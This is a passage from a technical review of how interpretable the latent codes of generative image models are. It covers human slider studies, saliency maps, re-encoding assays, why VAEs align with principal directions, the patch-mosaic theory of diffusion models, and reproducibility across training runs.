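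People solved more puzzles with the models that had higher scores. The two VAEs have the same DCI score, but people found one almost as hard as the autoencoder and the other almost as easy as the true factors. Comments from three students who thought aloud suggest why. On dSprites, one noticed that "dials 1 and 2 are moving the object in the diagonal way", as in the mixed code for the white square. The Sinelines VAE had separate coordinates for the line's slope and height, which a student quickly worked out. An average score doesn't show which factors a code has separated, and some mixtures are harder to use than others.

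Another 60 people did a task closer to reading a traversal. They had to judge whether one coordinate of an image was low, medium or high, with either traversals or sets of example images to help them. This task did not reliably distinguish the models. On Sinelines, people who used example images were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The students said they had matched pictures without working out what the coordinate meant. The autoencoder's examples sometimes varied so little that matching was easy. The true factors could also be hard to judge. For example, a shape rotated by almost 360° looks the same as one rotated by almost 0°, though one value is high and the other low.

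The layout of a traversal also mattered. People struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images, but judged vertical position almost perfectly. A static traversal can therefore make a coordinate look hard to read even when it controls only one property.

The third data set was handwritten digits, where the only true factor on record is the digit itself. Each of 105 people worked with one model, 15 people per model. With five coordinates, they solved 38% of the puzzles with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with the β-TCVAE. They solved 73% with a version of the β-TCVAE trained on digit labels to keep the digit in its own coordinate.

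Disentanglement researchers would expect this order, but the evidence for the unlabelled models is weak. The gap between the β-TCVAE and the autoencoder is about 2.7 standard errors. That would normally be significant, but Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests and set a much stricter threshold, which this gap would miss. The model trained with labels did meet the threshold against the autoencoder on one measure, the total error while people worked. So the best evidence on real data comes from a model that learned its most readable coordinate from labels.

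Ross and colleagues also asked students to name the coordinates of the digit models. Most could not name any of the autoencoder's coordinates. Four people gave one β-TCVAE coordinate four different names, "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", while everyone who named the digit coordinate in the model trained with labels gave it the same meaning.

People can solve a puzzle without understanding the sliders. When students couldn't work them out, they moved one slider until the displayed percentage of agreement stopped rising, then moved the next. One student said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. Lucky matches may also be more likely when a model can draw only a narrow range of images. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. The model trained with labels reconstructed digits more accurately than the ordinary β-TCVAE, so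 it could probably draw a wider range, yet people solved more puzzles with it.

The study's figures may make the hardest models look easier to understand than they are, because the analysis of the digits included only people who had solved at least one of seven puzzles. Only 42% of participants met this condition for the autoencoder with ten coordinates, compared with 88% for the ten-coordinate model trained with labels.

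### Saliency maps of single coordinates

If each coordinate has its own meaning, it might also depend on its own part of the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs with β set to 1, 5 or 10. They trained 20 models of each type at each setting, for a total of 120 per data set. The models had three coordinates for handwritten digits and six for dSprites.

For each model, they computed a saliency map for every coordinate and measured the correlation between each pair of maps. They then measured how the average correlation varied with β, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The rank correlation was −0.15 on the digits, so the maps became only slightly more distinct as β rose, but +0.43 on dSprites, where they became more alike.

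Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined the model with the most distinct maps on each data set. For dSprites this was a β-TCVAE with β = 1, which is an ordinary VAE. Even in these maps, one coordinate responded to the inside of a square in one image but only to the edges of the square in a similar image, and several coordinates often depended on the same part of the image.

Their explanation is that different factors can affect the same pixels. For example, the position and size of a shape are both visible from its edges, so a good encoder may use the same edges for both.

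A made-up example shows how the maps can mislead. Suppose each image contains a horizontal bar with its left edge at a and its right edge at b. The bar's centre is (a + b)/2 and its length is b − a. A code with these two numbers separates position and length perfectly, but each number depends equally on both edges, so maps that show only the strength of each pixel's contribution have the same pattern for both. The code (a, b) has maps that don't overlap, because each number depends on one edge. But raising a by 1 moves the bar's centre by 0.5 and shortens the bar by 1, so someone who chose the code with the more distinct maps would choose the one that mixes position and length.

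The result is therefore mainly evidence against using saliency maps to test disentanglement. It is weaker evidence about disentanglement itself, partly because Crabbé and van der Schaar used β as a proxy for the strength of disentanglement, and Locatello and colleagues had found that the random seed also has a large effect on disentanglement scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that training could instead control which pixels each coordinate uses. Training that penalised overlap between the maps would favour the code (a, b) in the example.

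Comparing decoded images suits the question better than comparing maps. *Where and What?* (2021) rotated the axes of a disentangled code and found that images changed more simply along the original axes than in other directions. It therefore proposes choosing models, without labels, by the total perceived change in their images along all the axes, with less change being better. But a coordinate that doesn't affect the image adds nothing to this total, so a model could also do well by leaving factors out.

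### Decoding a changed code and encoding it again

A person who judges a traversal watches the picture and can't see what happens to the other coordinates. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, measure this by sending the picture back through the encoder. They start from a random code z, replace coordinate j with another random value to get z′, decode both codes and encode the resulting images. With f as the encoder, g as the decoder and h(z) = f(g(z)), the response of coordinate k to a change in coordinate j is

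Mⱼₖ² = ½ · E[ (hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z))² ]

Re-encoding helps because a VAE's decoder learns to produce the same image from every code within a small range of noise. Re-encoding therefore mostly removes changes within that range and keeps changes that affect the image.

When j and k are the same coordinate, a response near 0 means that the coordinate is idle. If the encoder recovers the coordinate's value exactly, the response is 1, because the squared difference between two independent standard normal values averages 2 and the formula halves it. When j and k are different, any nonzero response means that changing one coordinate has moved the other.

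Suppose a model stores colour as a point on a circle and gives one image the code (0.8, 0.6). Setting the first coordinate to 0 gives (0, 0.6), which lies inside the circle, where no real image is encoded. If the decoder draws the colour of the nearest point on the circle, encoding the resulting image gives (0, 1), so the second coordinate has moved by 0.4 without anyone changing it. A person watching the traversal would see only the colour change, and would probably name the first coordinate "colour" without suspecting that the second matters just as much.

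Leeb and colleagues found such a pair in a β-VAE (24 coordinates, β = 4) that they trained on 3DShapes. Floor colour depended on coordinates 16 and 22 together, so neither can be fully interpreted without the other. The codes formed ten clusters in the plane of these two coordinates, one for each colour.

In the same model, changing coordinate 20 moved coordinate 4, but the reverse effect was weak. DCI linked coordinate 4 to the object's size because the two were correlated. When Leeb and colleagues used the true factors to limit each change to one factor, they found that coordinate 20 was the one that mainly controlled size. It also affected the object's shape indirectly, through coordinate 4. DCI can make this mistake because it ignores the decoder, which determines what someone sees when they move a slider.

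Latent responses can also miss mixing that is obvious in a traversal. In the mixed code for the white square, changing (0.8, 0.4) to (1.0, 0.4) moves the square diagonally. The encoder encodes the new image as (1.0, 0.4), so only the changed coordinate responds and the code looks unmixed. Detecting the mixture requires either a person to look at the images or knowledge of the true factors. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify structure without labels but can't determine what it means. The method also checks only changes along single coordinates, needs an encoder that recognises the decoder's images, and has so far been tested mainly on synthetic data.

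### Sliders for faces and animals

Studies with more realistic images have mostly tested interfaces. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to rebuild faces made by StyleGAN2, using one to ten sliders. The sliders controlled the directions that GANSpace ranks highest. Each added slider raised the number of actions by about 19% and lowered the odds of a better interpretability rating by about 34%. At that rate, going from one slider to five would cut the odds to about a fifth. These effects may be partly because the later sliders controlled lower-ranked directions, which could be harder to interpret on their own.

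In half of each person's tasks, every slider had a strip of preview images, in effect a traversal. With the strips, people took fewer actions but were not measurably faster or more accurate, and interpretability ratings did not improve significantly. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels on the sliders.

In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reported similar complaints from 15 students who rebuilt pictures of wild animals. The students used either eight directions for the whole latent space or directions computed separately for each neighbourhood. With both, they found it slightly unclear which features each control changed, especially when one control changed several. Their accuracy was similar with both, but they took longer with the local directions.

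Raters in *SliderSpace* (2025), which finds sliders for diffusion models, judged how diverse and useful the images were, so their ratings don't show whether they understood the sliders. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 people saw image grids for single dimensions of vision models and decided whether each dimension was about visual properties, meaning, both or neither. When they disagreed about a visual dimension, the dissenting answer was most often "neither" (43%), so people can disagree about whether a dimension is readable at all.

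People can read single coordinates when there are only a few, when each one matches a property they already have a word for, and when they can change its value themselves. It is much less certain that a higher disentanglement score makes a model trained without labels easier to read. In Ross and colleagues' study, the scores jump from 0.40 for the VAEs to 1.00 for generators built from the true factors. Leeb and colleagues trained β-VAEs with DCI scores of up to 0.73, so many trained models fall in the gap between those scores, which Ross and colleagues did not test.

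## What the training objective and the architecture determine

For linear models, researchers can largely work out what the coordinates represent from the loss and architecture, without studying the trained network. For VAEs with nonlinear decoders, they can derive mathematically only which codes training tends towards. For diffusion models, they can predict the generated images better than they can explain the internal variables.

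### Linear autoencoders and linear VAEs

A linear autoencoder multiplies the input by an encoder matrix B and then by a decoder matrix A, so it reconstructs x as ABx. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed that the error of such a network is minimized by a single product AB, which projects each input onto the subspace spanned by the leading principal components. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, where some small change in the weights still lowers the error. Training may slow down near a saddle point, but there are no worse local minima where it could get stuck.

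The best product AB doesn't determine A and B individually. For any invertible matrix C, the decoder AC and the encoder C⁻¹B give the same reconstruction of every input as A and B. For example, if a and b are an input's values on the first two principal components, the codes (a, b) and (2a + b, a − b) allow the same reconstruction. Baldi and Hornik expected training to end with a C that looks random, and gave this as the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the link with principal components.

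*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proved that a linear VAE recovers the principal components themselves. Its decoder computes Wz and adds noise of variance s² to every output. With a standard normal prior, rotating the latent space and adjusting W to match leaves p(x) unchanged, so the likelihood alone can't fix the axes. The encoder fixes them by adding independent noise to each latent coordinate.

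Suppose that s² = 1 and that W has the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1). The codes that could have produced a given x follow a normal distribution with the inverse covariance matrix

I + WᵀW/s²

which here is diagonal, with entries 5 and 2. The two coordinates are therefore independent given x, with variances 1/5 and 1/2, and the encoder can match this distribution exactly. After a 45° rotation of the latent space, the columns become (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). The diagonal entries of the matrix are then both 3.5, and the others are −1.5. The coordinates are now correlated given x, which independent noise can't reproduce. Even the best encoder leaves a gap of ½ ln(3.5²/10) ≈ 0.10 nats between the ELBO and ln p(x). Both models give the same p(x), but the ELBO is higher for the unrotated one.

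When the ELBO is at its maximum, the columns of W are scaled principal components, provided that the data vary by different amounts along them. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. If the columns aren't orthogonal, a tiny rotation can always raise the ELBO without changing the likelihood.

Their analysis also explains which coordinates stay idle. For a fixed s², the linear model uses a coordinate for a component only if the data's variance along that component exceeds s², and otherwise treats the variation as noise. In the linear case, the exact likelihood has the same effect as the KL term, which many researchers had blamed for idle coordinates. Raising β is like raising s², which fits the earlier calculation where a weak factor dropped out of the code at β = 4.

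### Why nonlinear VAEs tend to align with axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, extended this reasoning to neural networks. They showed that if the encoder could add correlated noise, rotating the latent space would leave the ELBO unchanged, just as it leaves the likelihood unchanged. Most VAEs use independent noise because it is easier to compute, which makes the ELBO higher for some rotations than for others.

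To see why, let J be the decoder's Jacobian at the code of some image, and let cⱼ be its column j, the change in every pixel per unit of coordinate j. Suppose the encoder's noise is small. The argument then has four steps:

1. Noise of variance σⱼ² in each coordinate adds Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ² to the average squared error.
2. With a decoder variance of s², this costs Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ²/(2s²) nats of reconstruction. The KL term adds −½ ln σⱼ² for each coordinate. Its other parts hardly depend on the noise, or don't change when the latent space rotates.
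3. The total is smallest when σⱼ² = s²/‖cⱼ‖², so coordinates with a larger effect on the image get less noise.
4. Inserting this value gives each coordinate a cost of ½ + ½ ln(‖cⱼ‖²/s²). Apart from constants, the sum is ½ ln(‖c₁‖² · ‖c₂‖² · …).

Rotating the latent space changes the columns but not the volume of the box they span. The product of the columns' lengths is never smaller than this volume, and equals it only if the columns are orthogonal. The rotation with the lowest loss therefore makes each coordinate change the image in a direction orthogonal to the others.

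With the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), the squared lengths are 4 and 1 and their product is 4. After the 45° rotation, both squared lengths are 2.5 and the product is 6.25. The cost rises by ½ ln(6.25/4) ≈ 0.22 nats per image. (The gap of 0.10 in the linear example was smaller because the decoder's noise there was large.)

Rotation increases only the KL term. If s² = 0.01, the unrotated coordinates have noise variances of 0.0025 and 0.01, and the rotated ones have 0.004 each. Both add 0.02 to the squared error, but the rotated code needs more precision overall to do so, because it can't concentrate precision in the direction to which the image is most sensitive.

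If the columns have equal lengths, rotating the code doesn't change the loss. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have squared lengths of 1, and so do any two columns that result from rotating them. Moving the white square sideways changes as many pixels as moving it up, so this mechanism doesn't favour (h, v) over a code rotated by 45°. It would favour (h, v) for a rectangle twice as tall as it is wide, because moving the rectangle sideways changes twice as many pixels as moving it up. The squared lengths would then be in the ratio 2 to 1, and rotating the code by 45° would raise the loss by ½ ln(1.5²/2) ≈ 0.06 nats.

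Rolínek and colleagues saw the same thing in trained models. They placed two independent, uniformly distributed factors in a three-dimensional space and trained linear β-VAEs on the resulting data. When both factors had the same scale, the codes were rotated by a different angle in each run, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. Stretching one factor by 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and stretching it by 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

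The β-VAE found directions along which the data vary by different amounts, as principal component analysis does. A search for independent coordinates would have found the right axes in all three cases, because rotating two uniform factors makes them dependent. The result contradicts the original argument for β-VAEs, that a penalty on the KL term favours independent factors.

To test whether the independent noise was responsible, Rolínek and colleagues also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could add correlated noise. The table gives their results on dSprites. The misalignment score measures how far the decoder's natural axes are from the latent coordinates and is zero when they coincide.

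| Model | Disentanglement score | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, independent noise | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ordinary VAE, independent noise | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, correlated noise allowed | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| random decoder | not measured | 1.86 |

With correlated noise, the β-VAE was barely better aligned than a random decoder. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the loss and the data stayed the same. The later experiment by Simon and colleagues with a more flexible encoder also supports this mechanism. But even the aligned models scored only 0.33, so alignment is far from enough to separate the factors of dSprites.

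The derivation assumes that each coordinate either is idle or has little noise. In the experiments, a simplified KL term based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the true KL term for at least 90% of training. The formal proof also minimises a slightly altered loss, and the paper calls the argument mildly indirect.

### How far this answers the impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that the distribution of images cannot determine the right coordinates. The mechanism above doesn't contradict them, because a VAE maximises the ELBO and not the likelihood. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, worked out the difference for nonlinear decoders. As the decoder's noise shrinks, the best ELBO that any encoder can reach approaches

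ln p(x) − [ Σⱼ ln‖cⱼ‖ − ln|det J| ]

The term in brackets is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. For two columns at an angle θ, it equals −ln sin θ.

This lets a VAE distinguish between models that are equivalent under the theorem, such as (h, v) and the warped code for the white square. At the code (0.76, 0.76), where the warped coordinates have effects 117° apart, the warped code lowers the ELBO by about 0.12 nats, while (h, v) doesn't lower it. With a uniform prior and little noise, the ELBO would therefore be higher for (h, v), the readable code.

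Reizinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three factors. VAEs recovered the factors better as the decoder's noise fell, and worse when the factors' effects weren't orthogonal. They also trained an ordinary VAE on drawings of simple shapes that varied in position, size and colour. In the best model, each coordinate had a correlation of at least 0.93 with its factor. They left out shape and rotation, which the β-VAE and FactorVAE also handled poorly.

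They suspect they succeeded because they chose data that suited the method, and that the data sets of Locatello and colleagues did not suit it. Their theorem also assumes that the code is as long as the observation, and in practice it is hard to know when the noise is small enough.

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, by Carl Allen (2024), asks what else a decoder needs. Allen counts a model as disentangled if the distribution of its decoded images splits into independent parts, one for each latent coordinate. He proves that this happens exactly when the decoder meets two conditions:

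- Each coordinate changes the image in a direction orthogonal to the others.
- The size of that change doesn't depend on the other coordinates.

Even simple images can fail the second condition. If the white square also varied in size, moving a large square would change more pixels than moving a small one, so position and size would not be independent in Allen's sense. Most people would still call them separate factors.

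Allen derives an exact formula for the encoder's best noise. The formula depends on the decoder's derivatives averaged over the cloud of codes for an image, so independent noise only encourages these conditions, which can fail at single points as long as the failures cancel out. He suggests this may be why VAEs separate factors so inconsistently. A higher β widens the clouds, which encourages the conditions over more of the latent space.

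A high β blurs a VAE's reconstructions. Allen trained VAEs on dSprites while lowering β from 1 to 0.001, and got both sharp reconstructions and well-separated factors.

If the true process and the learned decoder both meet the two conditions, and the VAE fits the distribution of images, the VAE's coordinates match the independent parts up to order and sign. Allen also needs a technical condition that rules out ties like the one between h and v. The match holds even with a normal prior, the case in which nonlinear ICA fails without extra information.

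But the result changes which factors count as correct. Suppose a simulator draws two normally distributed factors and mixes them before making an image. Allen's theory recovers the directions that are independent and orthogonal in the images, whatever numbers the simulator started from. He argues that nothing is lost, because the data contain no trace of the original numbers, though someone who wants to recover the simulator's settings would disagree.

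*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) offers a competing explanation based on the data. It argues that VAEs separate factors because distances between images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, happen to correlate with the factors researchers chose, and it rules out the regularisation term as the cause.

The data alone do not explain the alignment, since changing only the encoder's noise lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.33 to 0.12. But the two explanations partly agree. The length ‖cⱼ‖ is a distance under the reconstruction loss, so the noise favors orthogonal effects and the pixels determine which directions have them. A VAE may therefore align with head angle in one set of photographs and with a mixture of head angle and lighting in another.

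A GAN has no encoder, so it lacks this source of alignment. Allen notes that standard GANs don't separate factors on their own, but can if training also penalises certain derivatives of the generator.

### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model would only copy

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly could produce only its training images, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

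Given a noisy image xₜ, the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of all the training images xᵢ, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced xₜ:

wᵢ ∝ exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ·xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ)) )

Each denoising step moves the noisy image towards this average. As the noisy image gets closer to one training image, that training image's weight grows and the next step pulls more strongly towards it, until the process ends at that single training image.

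Real diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, but they also make new ones. The new images must therefore come from the ways the network differs from the perfect solution to its training objective, and these depend on its architecture.

Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues proposed one such explanation in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). Their theory is that denoising networks favour geometry-adaptive harmonic patterns, which are regular waves of different widths that follow the shapes in a picture. This preference would let the networks produce images beyond the training set.

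*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence for the theory in convolutional U-Nets, but adds that transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, don't appear to favour harmonic patterns. If so, the preference for these patterns is a property of one family of architectures and not of diffusion models in general. The paper's measure averages over networks with random weights, so it describes a preference that exists before training.

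### Building new images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli identified two restrictions in convolutional networks, locality and shift symmetry. Locality means that the output at each pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the input. Shift symmetry means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They calculated the best denoiser under each restriction, and in every case it is a formula that can be computed from the training images without training a network.

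Suppose there are only two training images, one with a white square at the top left and one with a white square at the bottom right. The formulas then allow different results:

- The perfect denoiser can produce only these two images.
- With shift symmetry alone, the weights also cover every shifted copy of the training images, so the result is one square in any position.
- With locality alone, each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on its neighbourhood. If no neighbourhood is large enough to include both places, the top left can follow one training image while the bottom right follows the other. The result can have one square, two squares or none.
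- With both restrictions, a neighbourhood can follow a patch from anywhere in either image, so there can be several squares in various places.

The number of possible images grows very quickly with the number of regions too far apart to affect each other. With four such regions, 1,000 training images would allow up to 1,000⁴, or a trillion, combinations. Kamb and Ganguli call these combinations patch mosaics, because each part fits its surroundings even though the parts come from different training images.

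The same process can produce errors, such as a person with the wrong number of limbs. In the example, nothing in the top left of the picture indicates whether the bottom right already contains a square. Kamb and Ganguli attribute these errors to the small size of the neighbourhoods late in generation.

They then gave the formulas and trained networks the same starting noise and measured how well the formula's image predicted the network's, pixel by pixel. On handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs of objects and faces of celebrities, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching type of network (1 would be a perfect prediction). For one type of network trained on faces, the version of the formula without shift symmetry did better, with a median of 0.90.

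This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of a neural network, because the theory predicts individual images and not just averages. It also explains an image directly by showing which training patches contributed to each part. But the networks were small and had no attention layers to connect distant parts of an image.

For U-Nets with attention, trained on the small photographs, the median r² fell to about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention turns the mosaic into coherent objects. Most image generators in use have attention. The theory also doesn't assign a meaning to any internal variable, such as a direction in h-space.

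### Locality from the network or from the images

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional network. Artem Lukoianov and colleagues replied in 2025 with a paper titled *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*.

A simple calculation shows how data could have this effect. Suppose two pixels each have variance 1, and we want the best linear estimate of the first one's true value from versions of both with added noise, also of variance 1. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbouring pixels might, the weights are 0.37 on the first pixel and 0.28 on the second. If their correlation is only 0.1, as it might be for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. The best estimate therefore relies mostly on nearby pixels, even though nothing in the calculation restricts it to a neighbourhood.

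The weights also depend on the noise variance. If it falls to 0.01, the weights for the two neighbouring pixels become 0.95 and 0.04, so the useful neighbourhood shrinks as the image becomes clearer.

Kamb and Ganguli also had to calibrate the size of the neighbourhood in their formulas separately for each stage of generation, and found that structure forms from coarse to fine. A network has the same layers at every step, so its architecture limits the size of the neighbourhood but doesn't explain why it should change. This is some evidence that the change comes from the data.

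The architecture may also matter, because a network has to be able to use the statistics of its data. Similarly, what the toy models of superposition stored depended on both their size and the data.

To separate the two explanations, one could train the same convolutional network on images with different correlations between distant pixels, or train a network without convolutions on ordinary photographs. U-Nets with attention can use distant pixels, and the local formula still partly predicts their images, but this doesn't separate the explanations because these networks also contain convolutions.

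## Whether the same structure appears across seeds, architectures and data

Interpreting a network takes a lot of work, so researchers would like the results to hold for other networks. If they don't, anyone who retrains a VAE from a different random seed has to interpret its latent coordinates again.

Two models can agree in several senses. Their outputs agree if the same code or noise produces the same image in both. Their geometry agrees if the distances and angles between their codes match. Their coordinates agree if each coordinate of one responds to the same property as some coordinate of the other.

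Suppose one autoencoder gives the white square the code (h, v), and another uses the same code rotated by 45°. The two have equal geometry but not equal coordinates, so their decoders produce different outputs from the same code. Given (0.6, 0.2), the first draws the square at h = 0.6 and v = 0.2, and the second at about h = 0.57 and v = −0.28. An explanation based on distances between codes carries over to any model with equal geometry, but a name for a coordinate carries over only if the coordinates are also equal.

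### Causal effects in six kinds of VAE

The comparison of six kinds of VAE by Roy and colleagues, described earlier, covered 90 training runs and used measures based on interventions. The causal effect strength (CES) of coordinate j is

CES(j) = E[ ‖g(z) − g(z̃)‖² ]

Here g is the decoder, and z̃ is the code z with coordinate j set to a value between −3 and 3. CES therefore summarizes a latent traversal as one number, the average squared change in the picture.

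Circuit modularity measures whether a network processes different factors in different parts. Roy and colleagues changed one factor of the input at a time, such as a shape's position, and recorded how much each unit in a layer changed. They correlated the changes across units for every pair of factors and subtracted the average correlation from 1. If three pairs have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the modularity is 0.3.

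| Data set | Correlation of CES with DCI | Best variant | Modularity, ordinary VAE | Modularity, DIP-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | −0.95 | β-VAE | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 3DShapes | −0.98 | DIP-VAE | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| MPI3D | no DCI scores | DIP-VAE, by MIG | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 0.18 | ordinary VAE | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| SmallNORB | 0.49 | ordinary VAE and β-TCVAE | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The modularity figures, which are for the latent layer, depend more on the data than on the model and don't match disentanglement. On CelebA, DIP-VAE had the highest modularity of all the models but one of the lowest DCI scores.

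Roy and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between disentanglement and causal effect held on every data set, but their figures show a negative correlation on only two. The correlations on CelebA and SmallNORB are positive and not significant, and MPI3D had no usable DCI scores because idle coordinates made some infinite.

Each correlation is also computed from at most five model averages. On dSprites, the β-VAE is far from the other four models, and without it the correlation is only about −0.42. The 3DShapes figure can be reproduced from the published averages only by leaving out DIP-VAE. With all five models, it is about −0.92.

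A better test is their experiment varying β on dSprites, though they ran only one seed per setting. As β rose from 1 to 16, CES fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57 with a dip at β = 8. Raising FactorVAE's γ from 10 to 80 changed neither measure, so the trade-off may come from the β-VAE's penalty rather than from disentanglement in general.

Their comparison of variants also has faults. They gave all three parts of the β-TCVAE's KL term a weight of 1, which makes its objective the same as the ordinary VAE's, so differences between the two models' results give a rough idea of how much chance matters. Their modularity scores were 0.39 and 0.46 on 3DShapes, and 0.17 and 0.24 on CelebA. For MPI3D, the paper lists FactorVAE as the best model, with a MIG of 0.079, but its full results show higher scores for DIP-VAE (0.105), the β-TCVAE (0.088) and the ordinary VAE (0.085).

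Changing only the seed could matter as much as changing the method, as Locatello and colleagues had found in their 12,000 models. The β-VAE's DCI score on dSprites ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 over three seeds. CES was generally more stable, so how strongly the coordinates affect the picture seems to vary less between runs than how they divide up the factors.

The sixth variant, VQ-VAE, replaces each vector from the encoder with the closest entry in a learned list of 512. If the entries are far apart, this rounding removes small changes to a coordinate and the picture stays the same. On dSprites, VQ-VAE reconstructed images best, but its average CES was 0.17, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary VAE. A low CES therefore doesn't mean that the code is unimportant. On 3DShapes its CES was 9.4, so CES isn't always near zero for discrete codes, although the paper's abstract suggests it is. Roy and colleagues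 propose measuring such models by swapping one entry for another.

### From images to tables, with a corrected measure

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether findings about image models also hold for models trained on tables, such as records of bank customers. They trained five kinds of VAE on four tables and on dSprites, with three seeds each, 75 runs in total.

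They also corrected CES. The original measure moves every coordinate from −3 to 3, even if its actual values occupy a much narrower range, so it can include images decoded from codes that never occur. The new version moves each coordinate three standard deviations either way from its mean. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a roughly linear decoder, the old measure gives a result ten times as large as the new one. The paper says the old method tests a coordinate with a variance of 0.01 at 300 standard deviations from the mean, but the correct figure is 30, because the standard deviation is 0.1.

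This example also leaves out the spread of the means across images. A VAE's encoder can add very little noise for each image while the means vary widely, and moving the coordinate from −3 to 3 is then reasonable. Roy and colleagues allow for this by using the spread of the means or the typical noise, whichever is larger. If a coordinate's codes have an overall variance of 1, as the prior encourages, the larger of the two is usually at least about 0.7, so the correction is small. It matters more for coordinates whose codes vary little over the whole data set.

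The abstract reports that modularity was about 50% lower on tables than on images, but the paper's averages, 0.092 and 0.125, differ by 26%. The ordinary VAE's modularity was about half as high on tables, but the β-VAE's was higher on tables than on dSprites. The follow-up also defines modularity differently, by how evenly each coordinate responds to different groups of inputs, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. When Roy and colleagues assigned the inputs to groups at random, modularity averaged 0.080, compared with 0.099 for meaningful groups, so most of the score doesn't depend on the groups being meaningful.

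The β-VAE shows the clearest difference between tables and images. With β = 4, its CES on dSprites was about four fifths of the ordinary VAE's. On a table of census records about income, its CES was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the ordinary VAE, so changing a latent coordinate had almost no effect on the output. Its reconstruction error on that table was also twice the ordinary VAE's. The same β can therefore have a modest effect on one data set and make nearly the whole code inactive on another. Across all 75 models, CES had a correlation of −0.89 with reconstruction error, so a low CES may mean only that the model reconstructs its data badly. Roy and colleagues tried one value of β, and their only image data set was dSprites, so the comparison doesn't cover photographs.

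They also traced how information flows through the encoder by changing part of the input while freezing one layer at its original values. In the follow-up, freezing any layer blocked almost the whole effect, as it must when the layers form a single chain. The earlier study had reported that the third layer of a convolutional encoder carried almost none of the effect (0.001, compared with 0.139 for the first). The follow-up attributes the difference to convolutions, but that encoder's layers also form a single chain, so the earlier result is hard to interpret.

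Neither study directly tested whether different runs learn the same coordinates, which would require matching each coordinate of one run with a coordinate of another. Both compared summary scores, and even these changed considerably with the data.

### The same noise, the same picture

The evidence of agreement is much stronger for diffusion models. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the same starting noise to different models trained on the same images. They used samplers that add no fresh noise, so each model always produces the same image from the same starting noise. They generated 10,000 pairs of images, one from each of two models, and defined the reproducibility score as the share of pairs to which a copy-detection network gave a similarity above 0.6.

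One comparison covered seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The models included U-Nets and a transformer, and differed in training method, sampler and the way they added noise to images. Even the two least similar models had a reproducibility score of 0.7.

This is expected because, at each step, the best possible prediction of the noise depends only on the distribution of the images. If the sampler adds no randomness, two networks that predict perfectly for the same distribution must therefore produce the same image from the same noise, whatever their architecture.

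Zhang and colleagues found that models agreed in two situations. With few training images, large models memorised them, and the images they generated closely matched those from the formula for the perfect denoiser, which can only copy training images. With many training images, the models agreed again but generated new images. Zhang and colleagues believe these models have learned the distribution behind the training images.

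They supported this in two ways. On artificial data with a known distribution, a model's predictions approached the correct ones as the training set grew. They also generated images with one trained model and trained a second on them, so the true distribution was the first model's own. The two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80.

GANs and VAEs did not show this agreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models don't capture the distribution well, but there is a simpler explanation. Rotating standard normal noise doesn't change its distribution, so a perfect GAN generator stays perfect if it first rotates z, but it gives a different image for the same z. This can't happen in a diffusion model, because the fixed procedure that turns images into noise determines which noise belongs to which image.

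Zhang and colleagues found that when the models were used to fill in missing parts of images, U-Nets still agreed with each other but agreed much less with transformers. They suggest this may be because the filling-in method uses the derivatives of the network's output, which might differ even where the outputs are similar, and because it gives the networks inputs unlike those they trained on. If the derivatives do differ, saliency maps of two such models might also differ, since many saliency methods rely on derivatives.

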